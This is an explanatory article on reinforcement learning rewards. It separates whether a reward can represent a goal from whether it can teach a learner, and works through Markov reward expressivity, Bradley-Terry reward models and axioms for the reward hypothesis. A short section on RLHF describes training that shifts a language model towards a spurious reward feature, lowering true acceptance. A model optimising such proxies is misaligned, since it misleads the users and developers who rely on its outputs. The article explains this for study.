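# Whether a reward can represent a goal and whether it can teach it

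## The two jobs of a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer chooses the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, and it has two jobs. It defines the behaviour the designer wants, and it guides the agent towards that behaviour. A reward function can do one job well and the other badly, so a designer who sees an agent behaving poorly has to work out which job failed before trying to fix the problem.

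### Agents, returns and values

A robot stands at the foot of a ladder with three rungs. Its two actions are climbing one rung and letting go, which drops it back to the ground. The ladder is the environment, and the robot's current height is the state. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top rung, where the attempt ends, and 0 after every other action. This is a scalar reward, meaning a single number rather than a list of numbers for separate objectives. It is also a Markov reward, because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier steps.

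A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives $k$ steps after the first one is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that always climbs collects 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.81. The value of a policy is its average return from a given state. From the ground, the value is 0.81 for always climbing, about 0.39 for tossing a fair coin before each action, and 0 for always letting go. The reward therefore produces a policy ordering, which is a ranking of policies from worse to better. This ordering matches the preferences of someone who wants the robot at the top soon.

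### From human comparisons to a reward model

For many tasks people give a language model, nobody can write a rule as simple as the one for the ladder. Developers often learn the reward from people instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability distribution over possible outputs to each prompt. Human raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to many such choices.

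Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for reward models in RLHF. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of output $A$ for prompt $x$, the chance that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

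If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every output's score for a prompt doesn't change these chances, and a score has no meaning on its own.

Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, averaged over the comparisons, where the gap is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen output two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

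Reinforcement learning comes next, typically with a policy gradient method. The language model writes several outputs for a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable, then repeats this on new prompts. The adjustment depends on differences in score, so even a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly gives little guidance when all the language model's likely outputs get about the same score.

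Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become less trustworthy on outputs unlike the ones that raters saw. The full objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

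$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this step as tilting the reference distribution by the reward. A one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. In either case, the odds begin very low for an output that the starting model would almost never write, so the starting model affects even the best policy that training could reach.

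### Two tests

The first job of a reward is to represent a goal. The representation test is whether some reward of a given kind orders behaviour as the designer intends. It compares the values of policies under that reward with the designer's ranking of them, and doesn't involve a learner. The expressivity of that kind of reward is the range of goals that pass the test.

The second job calls for a teaching test, which checks whether a particular learner reaches good behaviour from a particular starting policy with a given amount of experience. The result can change if any of these three changes, even if the reward stays the same.

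If the ladder has twenty rungs and nothing else changes, the reward still passes the representation test. Always climbing is still the best policy, with a value of $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, and a policy that sometimes lets go still ranks below it. But suppose a learner has no prior information about the ladder and initially chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. It receives only rewards of 0 until it happens to climb twenty times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million actions on average. In 100,000 actions, it has roughly a one in twenty chance of receiving a nonzero reward.

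If the same learner starts with a policy that climbs nine times out of ten, it first succeeds after about 72 actions on average. An agent that has a map of the ladder needs no attempts, because it can work out the values backwards from the top.

### Where the distinction comes from

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which conditions preferences must meet for this to hold. The hypothesis concerns only whether a reward can represent a goal. Even if it were true of every goal, some of the rewards could still be useless to a learner.

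Sorg (2011), in the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, drew attention to the second job by observing that standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour. For example, a designer may want a chess program to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a punishment for losing represent that goal accurately, but the feedback is sparse, and a learner may struggle to trace a loss back to the move that caused it. An additional reward for taking the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback, although capturing queens is not the goal.

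Sorg also noted that many reward functions encode the same preferences but can lead to different behaviour, depending on the agent. So a designer who has completely settled the goal must still choose which reward to use. Sorg went further and proposed that the agent's reward could depart from the designer's preferences to suit the agent's limitations.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between reward as the definition of a task and reward as the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn the task efficiently. They credit the distinction to Sorg's thesis, among other work, and their own paper is about defining the task. In their thought experiment, Alice, the designer, has a task in mind and must turn it into a signal for Bob, the learner. In the DeepMind blog post on the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) suggest that her task might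 begin as a phrase such as "balance this pole", or as a picture of any winning position on a chessboard. This raises the questions of what a task is and which signal can convey it to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer to the second, which leaves Alice free to think of the task however she likes. She may know the environment in every detail, while Bob has to learn about it by interacting with it.

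Abel and colleagues also want a task to specify more than a best policy. Their example is a textbook four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best behaviour, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. Alice presumably has a view on which is worse, so they let her specify a set of acceptable policies or a fuller ranking. They count a reward as realising her task only when the resulting values satisfy her specification, and they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward by this standard.

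The proof does not depend on Bob's abilities. Abel and colleagues state as an assumption that they ignore the role of reward in shaping the learning process, and they name learning dynamics as an important subject for future work. The restriction makes sense because a proof that no reward can express a task holds for every learner, however good its algorithm. But when their method finds a reward that does express the task, it does not show how long Bob will need to learn it.

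One experiment by Abel and colleagues nevertheless shows both jobs on a single graph. They ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, on the grid with the fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The task was to follow either of two very cautious policies. In the cells next to the fire, these policies choose a safe direction at right angles to the obvious one and rely on slips to make progress. The researchers compared the usual reward (+1 for the goal, −1 for the fire) with a reward they computed from the task, averaging over 50 runs each. With the computed reward, the agent quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it settled slightly short of matching one, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

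The shortfall that remained at the end of training is a failure of representation, and longer training would not remove it. The difference in speed reflects how well the rewards teach, but the comparison is uneven because the computed reward had a good deal of knowledge about the acceptable policies built into it.

### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the distinction using the linguistic terms syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they produce, given a rule for adding them up over time and averaging them over random outcomes. Two reward functions mean the same thing when they produce the same preferences. Doubling the reward at the top of the ladder therefore doesn't change its meaning, because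 the preferences stay the same.

Distinguishing a goal's form from its meaning raises two questions about a goal language (any systematic way of writing goals down), namely which goals it can express and which calculations its form makes easy. Abel and Ho call these easy calculations its "computational affordances". Markov rewards allow dynamic programming, the kind of backwards calculation that solves the ladder from the top down. In a catalogue of goal languages, Abel and Ho show that expressivity and ease of computation need not increase together. Lexicographic goals, which rank several objectives in strict order of priority, can express more than Markov rewards but do not support dynamic programming. Distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole spread of possible returns and not just their average, expresses no more than a Markov reward does, but it can help an agent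 generalise.

They also compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". Both ask for much the same behaviour, but the second is a better place to start planning because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Ease of computation is related to teaching but is not the same. Whether a reward supports dynamic programming depends on its form, so the answer is the same for the twenty-rung ladder as for the three-rung one. The coin-tossing learner can't benefit from that support because it has no map to calculate with. To judge whether a reward can teach a goal, we need to know the learner, the starting policy and the budget as well as the reward.

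### A right reward exists, but the agent gets another

Both tests leave out misestimation, a common failure in RLHF. A scalar reward that orders outputs as the designer intends may well exist, but the trained reward model may be a different function. Some risk of this comes with the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that developers train the reward model to approximate human preferences because nobody observes the true reward.

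Human preferences in this sense are the choices that raters actually make, sometimes in a hurry. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who partly fall back on habits, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. Choices shaped by such habits can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Suppose that on careful reading output A deserves a score of 1.0 and output B a score of 0.5, but B is shorter and a rater who skims adds 0.8 points for brevity. The comparisons will then support scores of 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, and raters will choose B about 57% of the time. The data will look consistent, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters will only estimate the wrong scores more precisely.

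Optimisation can then enlarge the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that tracks what users would accept and a spurious feature that was correlated with it in the preference data. If the two stop being correlated after deployment, training on the reward can shift a language model towards outputs with more of the spurious feature. In a small example from the paper, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive during training.

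Lists of problems with RLHF tend to group misestimation with failures of representation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, summarises a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues that lists both reward misgeneralisation and the difficulty of representing diverse human values with a single reward. Misgeneralisation, where a reward model gives wrong scores to unfamiliar outputs, is a form of misestimation, and better or more varied comparisons can reduce it. Better comparisons will not help if no single scalar reward can represent the values in question.

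The representation test therefore applies both to Markov rewards as a class and to the particular reward in use. Every Markov reward fails the test when none can express the task, while a misestimated reward model fails even though another reward would have passed. The table below sorts the cases that follow by whether the reward in use represents the goal and whether it can teach it.

| | Teaches this learner | Does not teach this learner |
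|---|---|---|
| **Represents the goal** | | |
| **Does not represent the goal** | | |

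## A two-state task that no Markov reward can express

An agent moves back and forth between two states, left and right. It starts on the left, and in each state it has the same two actions, both of which take it to the other state. Alice, the designer in the thought experiment, wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. She accepts either action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, or the reverse. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward expresses this task.

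The policy $\pi_{12}$ takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other three policies are named the same way. Alice accepts $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ and rejects $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

### Why every reward fails

A Markov reward for this environment consists of four numbers. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the rewards for the two actions on the right. The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the right at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The value of policy $\pi_{ij}$ is therefore

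$$V_{ij} = L_i(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots) + R_j(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots) = \frac{L_i+\gamma R_j}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to about $5.26\,L_i + 4.74\,R_j$. Three attempts at a reward give these values:

| Rewards | $\pi_{12}$ (good) | $\pi_{21}$ (good) | $\pi_{11}$ (bad) | $\pi_{22}$ (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1 = R_2 = 1$, others 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| $L_1 = 0.9$, $R_1 = 1$, others 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9.47 | 0 |
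| all four equal to 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first attempt favours $\pi_{12}$ and puts the other good policy last. The second gives both good policies the same value, but $\pi_{11}$ gets twice as much. The third produces a four-way tie. In every row the two good values have the same sum as the two bad ones, apart from rounding. This is true of any reward Alice could choose, because each pair of policies uses each of the four numbers once:

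$$V_{12}+V_{21} = \frac{L_1+L_2+\gamma(R_1+R_2)}{1-\gamma^2} = V_{11}+V_{22}.$$

Now suppose both good policies are optimal, with value $V^*$. Their values sum to $2V^*$, so the bad policies' values do too. Neither bad policy can have a value above $V^*$, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. It doesn't help Alice to ask only that each good policy beat each bad one, because the good policies' values would then need a larger sum than the bad policies' values, and the two sums are equal.

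Abel and colleagues add that the task is inexpressible for every transition function and every discount factor. With other transitions, the visits may not match, so the two sums can differ. The task is still inexpressible because any combination of optimal actions, one for each state, is also an optimal policy.

### Why a single policy is easier

Under a Markov reward, each state has a set of optimal actions. Which of these the agent picks in one state doesn't affect which actions are optimal in the other, so any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is optimal. If $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ must be optimal too.

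With a single deterministic policy, each list has only one action, so the problem doesn't arise. Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time is optimal under some Markov reward. They call the question of expressivity "rather trivial" in this form.

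So Alice could pick one of her two acceptable policies and reward that, as in the first row of the table. A learner that finds the best policy will then behave acceptably, even though the reward doesn't represent her task. But the same reward ranks $\pi_{21}$, which she likes just as much, below both policies she rejects. Skalse and Abate explain that in a complex environment such as robotics, learners usually can't find the best policy, so the reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies they might produce.

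Even when Alice accepts only one policy, a reward can't always make it better than every other policy. Suppose the environment is changed so that action 2 on the left keeps the agent on the left forever, and Alice accepts only $\pi_{21}$. An agent that follows either $\pi_{21}$ or $\pi_{22}$ never reaches the right-hand state, so the two policies produce identical experience. Alice can make $\pi_{21}$ optimal, but she can't make it better than $\pi_{22}$ because the two have identical values under every reward.

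This exception seems harmless, since Alice could never observe the difference she was asking for. The original two-state task is harder to dismiss, because the agent visits both states and all four policies behave differently. Bowling and colleagues reject the unreached-state preference because it breaks one of their background assumptions, and the two-state preference because it breaks one of their axioms for rational goals.

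### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues let Alice describe a task in three ways. She can give a set of acceptable policies, which divides all deterministic policies into good and bad. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) give the example of reaching the goal in fewer than ten steps on average. She can also order the policies, using as many grades as she likes and leaving some pairs unranked. For example, she would need three grades if she wanted the agent to reach the goal within five steps, or failing that within ten, and otherwise not to try.

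Her third option is an ordering of trajectories, which ranks equal-length sequences of states and actions. This lets her say how the agent should reach a goal. For example, she might want it to get there safely in under thirty steps, or else to get to an intermediate point in under twenty. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their values from the start state follow the ordering, and it expresses an ordering of trajectories if their discounted returns do.

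When Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, she also has to decide whether they must all be equally good. Suppose she accepts every policy in the two-state environment except $\pi_{22}$. On the strict reading, the three acceptable policies must have the same value, and $\pi_{22}$ must have a lower one. No reward achieves this, because $V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21} - V_{11}$, so if the three acceptable policies have the same value, $\pi_{22}$ has it too.

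On the looser reading, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for action 1 in either state meets this condition, giving $\pi_{11}$ a value of 10, $\pi_{12}$ 5.26, $\pi_{21}$ 4.74 and $\pi_{22}$ zero. Abel and colleagues treat the strict reading as standard because it amounts to an ordering of policies with two grades.

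Their theorem is that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can express. The two-state example proves all three parts, because a set of acceptable policies is a special case of an ordering, and the returns of two-step trajectories, $L_i + \gamma R_j$, obey the same equation as the values. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are. It also assumes that the environment is finite and that the reward depends on the same state description that the agent uses.

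### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes an environment and a task, and returns a reward that expresses the task or correctly reports that none exists. It uses linear programming, a standard way of maximising a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has four steps.

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting a use $k$ steps from the start as $\gamma^k$. For $\pi_{12}$ this gives 5.26 uses of action 1 on the left, 4.74 uses of action 2 on the right, and zero for the other two combinations. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards.
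2. Find every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute its counts too. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and require each fringe policy to have a value at least $\varepsilon$ lower.
4. Search for the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the best $\varepsilon$ is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does.

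(The rewards need some upper and lower limit, since doubling all of them would double $\varepsilon$.)

In the two-state task, both bad policies are on the fringe, so the program has to satisfy $V_{11} + \varepsilon \le V_{12}$ and $V_{22} + \varepsilon \le V_{21}$. Adding these gives $V_{11} + V_{22} + 2\varepsilon \le V_{12} + V_{21}$. Since $V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}$, $\varepsilon$ can't be positive, and the procedure reports that no reward expresses Alice's task.

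The procedure is fast because it checks only the fringe. The four-by-three grid with the goal and the fire has nine cells where the agent chooses among four actions, so it has 262,144 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 27 neighbours that differ from it in one cell. Checking neighbours is enough because the policy improvement theorem, a classic result, implies that an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever making the policy worse.

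Suppose the program has found rewards that make every acceptable policy better than every fringe policy. An improving path that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy, which is worse. The path ends at an optimal policy, so some optimal policy is acceptable. An improving path from any unacceptable policy to that optimal one must pass through a fringe policy to enter the set. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

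Alice can use the same reasoning to test a task before she runs anything. If a reward can express the task, she can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the acceptable set. Her two-state task fails this test because $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ differ in both states, and every route between them passes through a policy she rejects.

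The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, but the description of a policy ordering can itself be very large. A full ranking of the policies in even this small grid would have 262,144 entries. Alice also has to know the transition probabilities to compute the counts, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know them.

The procedure works only if rewards can be any real number. Abel and colleagues prove that finding the rewards is NP-hard when they can take only finitely many values, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem, using rewards of 0 and 1 that depend only on the state the agent lands in. Solving the puzzle means assigning true or false to each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds, for example that at least one of three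 given variables is true.

Each variable gets two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal chance. Alice demands that this action rank strictly between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. For the condition on three variables, she adds an action that leads to one of their three "true" states at random, and demands that it rank above a guaranteed 0. At least one of those states must then have a reward of 1. A fast method for finding 0-or-1 rewards would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

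### One task in several environments

Alice may want one reward that works in several environments, for example because she doesn't know which one the agent will face. If the environments share their states and actions, she can put the constraints from all of them into a single linear program. This program may have no solution even when the program for each environment alone has one.

Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the agent starts by moving to state A or state B at random. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so her task amounts to reaching A and staying there. In the second, the actions' effects are swapped, so the same task amounts to reaching B and staying there. A reward of 1 in A and −1 in B works for the first environment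 and the reverse works for the second, but no assignment of rewards to states works for both.

This example works only if rewards can't depend on the action. If Alice can give a reward of 1 for action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and 0 otherwise, the same reward works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove it. Still, the example shows why a reward attached to outcomes can stop expressing a task when the dynamics change.

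### How often it happens

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states, three actions and random transitions. They drew 200 sets for each data point and varied six things, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that expressed them. More tasks were expressible on the looser reading of acceptability than on the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew and, most noticeably, as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

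These shares describe arbitrary sets of policies, which may not resemble the tasks designers want. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, each with eight neighbours. Two different policies picked at random have a one in ten chance of being neighbours, and a pair that aren't neighbours can't form an expressible set. The policies a designer would accept often have more structure. "Any route is fine as long as it avoids the fire" allows several actions in some cells and forbids others, which fits the lists of optimal actions much better. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

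The researchers also used the linear program to design the reward that sped up Q-learning on the grid with the fire, compared with the usual reward. Each run had 250 episodes of ten steps, and after each episode they counted how many actions differed between the agent's current policy and the nearest acceptable one.

The program's last step is one plausible reason for the faster learning. It makes the gap between acceptable policies and their neighbours as wide as it can, so a single wrong action greatly reduces the agent's return, and the agent needs fewer samples to detect a large drop. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

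### Two rewards instead of one

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) expresses the two-state task with two rewards instead of one. The first gives +1 for each use of action 2, and the second gives −1. A policy is acceptable if its value is at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second, so the discounted number of uses of action 2 must lie between 2 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that number is 0 for $\pi_{11}$, 4.74 for $\pi_{12}$, 5.26 for $\pi_{21}$ and 10 for $\pi_{22}$, so only the two good policies pass. These limits work only because every action switches the state. If action 1 kept the agent on the left, for example, $\pi_{12}$ would never use action 2 and would fail.

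In Miura's general result, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts. A single reward with a pass mark can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no weighted average of good points is also a weighted average of bad points. The two-state task fails this condition because the point halfway between $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ is also halfway between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

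Several rewards can express a task if no single bad point is an average of good ones. This always holds for deterministic policies, provided no good policy has the same counts as a bad one. The number of rewards never has to exceed the number of bad policies, though a large environment can have very many bad policies. The agent also no longer has one sum to maximise, so it needs an algorithm that can handle constraints. Miura leaves the method for finding suitable rewards to future work.

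### Adding memory to the state

The other repair keeps the single reward and changes the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, treats the procedure as also a diagnostic, because when it finds no reward, the state description may omit something the task depends on.

A clear example is the task "always move in the same direction". Suppose an agent starts in a random cell of a ten-by-ten grid, and its state is its position. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal in every cell, so wandering aimlessly is also optimal. Whether "east" is the right move depends on whether the agent was already heading east, but its state doesn't include its previous direction. Abel and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise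 or anticlockwise.

If the state also records the last move, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats that move and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that keeps going in one direction gets 0 for its first move and 1 for every later move, for a return of 9. The return is the same for all four directions, and any turn lowers it.

Adding the last move to the state makes the learning problem larger. Each cell now comes in five versions, one for each possible last move and one for the start, so the grid has 500 states instead of 100. Basic Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, so it needs 2,000 estimates instead of 400. Unless the agent has some way to generalise, it can't apply what it learns about going east after a move east to going east after a move north. A task that depends on the last five moves would need more than 100,000 states.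 Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards rather than rewards that depend on the whole history. Temporal logic can compactly describe tasks that depend on a long history, but the agent still has to keep track of what has happened.

The same repair works for the two-state task. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with a simple procedure that resolves it by constructing a new state. For example, the state can record the last action, and the reward can be 1 whenever the agent switches to the other action. Both good policies then have a value of 9, and both bad ones have a value of 0. The environment grows from two states to five.

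The reward alone could depend on the last action, while the agent still sees only "left" or "right". The four policies would keep the same values, so this reward would represent Alice's task. But the agent would sometimes receive 1 and sometimes 0 for action 2 on the right, depending on what it had just done on the left. Its estimate of that action's value would shift whenever its behaviour on the left changed, and the standard proof that Q-learning converges would no longer apply.

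A language model has this kind of memory within a single answer, because its state includes the prompt and everything it has written so far. It usually has no memory across separate conversations. Suppose a publisher wants a model to use the same spelling, British or American, in all its answers, and doesn't mind which. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't express this. For two equally common prompts, the average scores of the two consistent policies have the same sum as those of the two mixed policies, as in the two-state task, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixed ones. The publisher could have the reward model score answers to several prompts together, but raters would then have to compare sets of answers. It could instead choose British spelling and reward that.

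## Which goals can be written as a reward

The two-state task is one goal that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues worked out in general which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of steps, each with an observation and an action. Because chance affects what happens, the preference also has to cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another.

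The preference doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about. Alice prefers one policy to another if, for all histories beyond some length, she prefers those the first policy produces to those the second produces.

Bowling and colleagues also let the discount vary from step to step. Each step $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the return of a three-step history is

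$$r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

A discount of 0 ends an attempt because no later reward counts, and a discount of 1 at every step makes the return a plain sum of rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) credits Silviu Pitis with deriving this kind of return from conditions on preferences in 2019. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind can represent a preference between histories exactly when the preference meets five conditions. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

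### The five conditions

Suppose Alice has a household robot, and each history is one way it could spend the afternoon.

Completeness requires Alice to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. She violates this condition if she can't say whether clean dishes are better or worse than watered plants, but doesn't consider them equally good.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study raters who may answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for example because one drive is faster and the other safer. A single score per trajectory cannot record that answer, so they fit one score per objective, which is harder. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score gap, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the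 raters that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss.

Transitivity requires that if Alice prefers dishes to plants and plants to an idle afternoon, she also prefers dishes to an idle afternoon. If she instead prefers an idle afternoon to dishes, her preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity.

Independence concerns lotteries that share an outcome. Suppose Alice would rather have the robot do the dishes than water the plants, and she can choose between two coin tosses. In both, the robot does the laundry on tails. On heads, it does the dishes in the first and waters the plants in the second. Independence requires her to choose the first, whatever the odds of heads.

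Suppose Alice prefers clean dishes to an idle robot, and an idle robot to a house fire. Continuity requires that there be some risk of fire, perhaps one in ten million, at which she is indifferent between leaving the robot idle and letting it wash the dishes.

The last condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns a step that comes before something else. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot washes the dishes or stays idle, and it has to recharge first in one of the two cases. If recharging has a discount of 1, Alice must not mind which case that is. For other discounts, the odds change. Writing $t \cdot A$ for step $t$ followed by lottery $A$, Alice must be indifferent between these two lotteries, for all $A$ and $B$:

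$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In other words, putting $t$ first multiplies the strength of her preference for $A$ over $B$ by $\gamma(t)$, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses an earlier condition that is easier to grasp. It requires preferences to be memoryless, meaning that what has already happened doesn't change what Alice wants next. Formally, she prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when she prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four conditions, this is equivalent to temporal $\gamma$-indifference with discounts that may exceed 1. Their own version rules out discounts above 1, so no step can magnify the differences between what follows it.

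### From preferences to rewards

The first four conditions guarantee a utility function $u$ that gives every history a number, so that Alice always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Adding a constant to $u$ changes none of her preferences, so we can set the utility of the empty history $\varepsilon$ to 0. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that contains only step $t$. Now take temporal $\gamma$-indifference with a history $h$ as $A$ and the empty history as $B$. The two lotteries have equal utility, and multiplying both sides by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

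$$u(t\cdot h)+\gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Since $u(\varepsilon)=0$ and $u(t)=r(t)$, this is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this rule one step at a time shows that the utility of any history equals its return. Conversely, if utilities follow the rule, then $u(t\cdot h)-\gamma(t)u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every history $h$. This difference is therefore the same for any two histories, and setting the two differences equal and rearranging gives temporal $\gamma$-indifference.

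Bowling and colleagues use the rule to build the reward from Alice's preferences. Their algorithm only needs to compare single steps and steps taken twice in a row. Taking a step $t$ twice has utility $r(t)+\gamma(t)r(t)$, so $\gamma(t)=u(t\cdot t)/u(t)-1$, as long as $u(t)$ isn't 0.

The same formula can show that a goal doesn't fit. Suppose watering the plants once has a utility of 10 for Alice, but watering them twice has a utility of only 6 because the roots begin to rot. The formula gives a discount of $6/10-1=-0.4$, which isn't allowed. With any allowed discount, a second watering would leave the total at 10 or raise it.

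### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Alice's preferences about the plants still meet the first four conditions, and those are enough if the reward may depend on the past. She can pay the robot the change in utility that each step brings:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

The robot gets 10 for the first watering and −4 for the second, which add up to 6. The intermediate utilities cancel in the same way in any longer history, so the undiscounted sum of the rewards is the utility of the whole history. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference, which the two-state task violates, is therefore needed only to make the reward depend on the current step alone.

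Rewarding changes in utility can require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited computing power may be unable to calculate such a reward. In the plant example, it is enough to remember whether the robot has already watered the plants.

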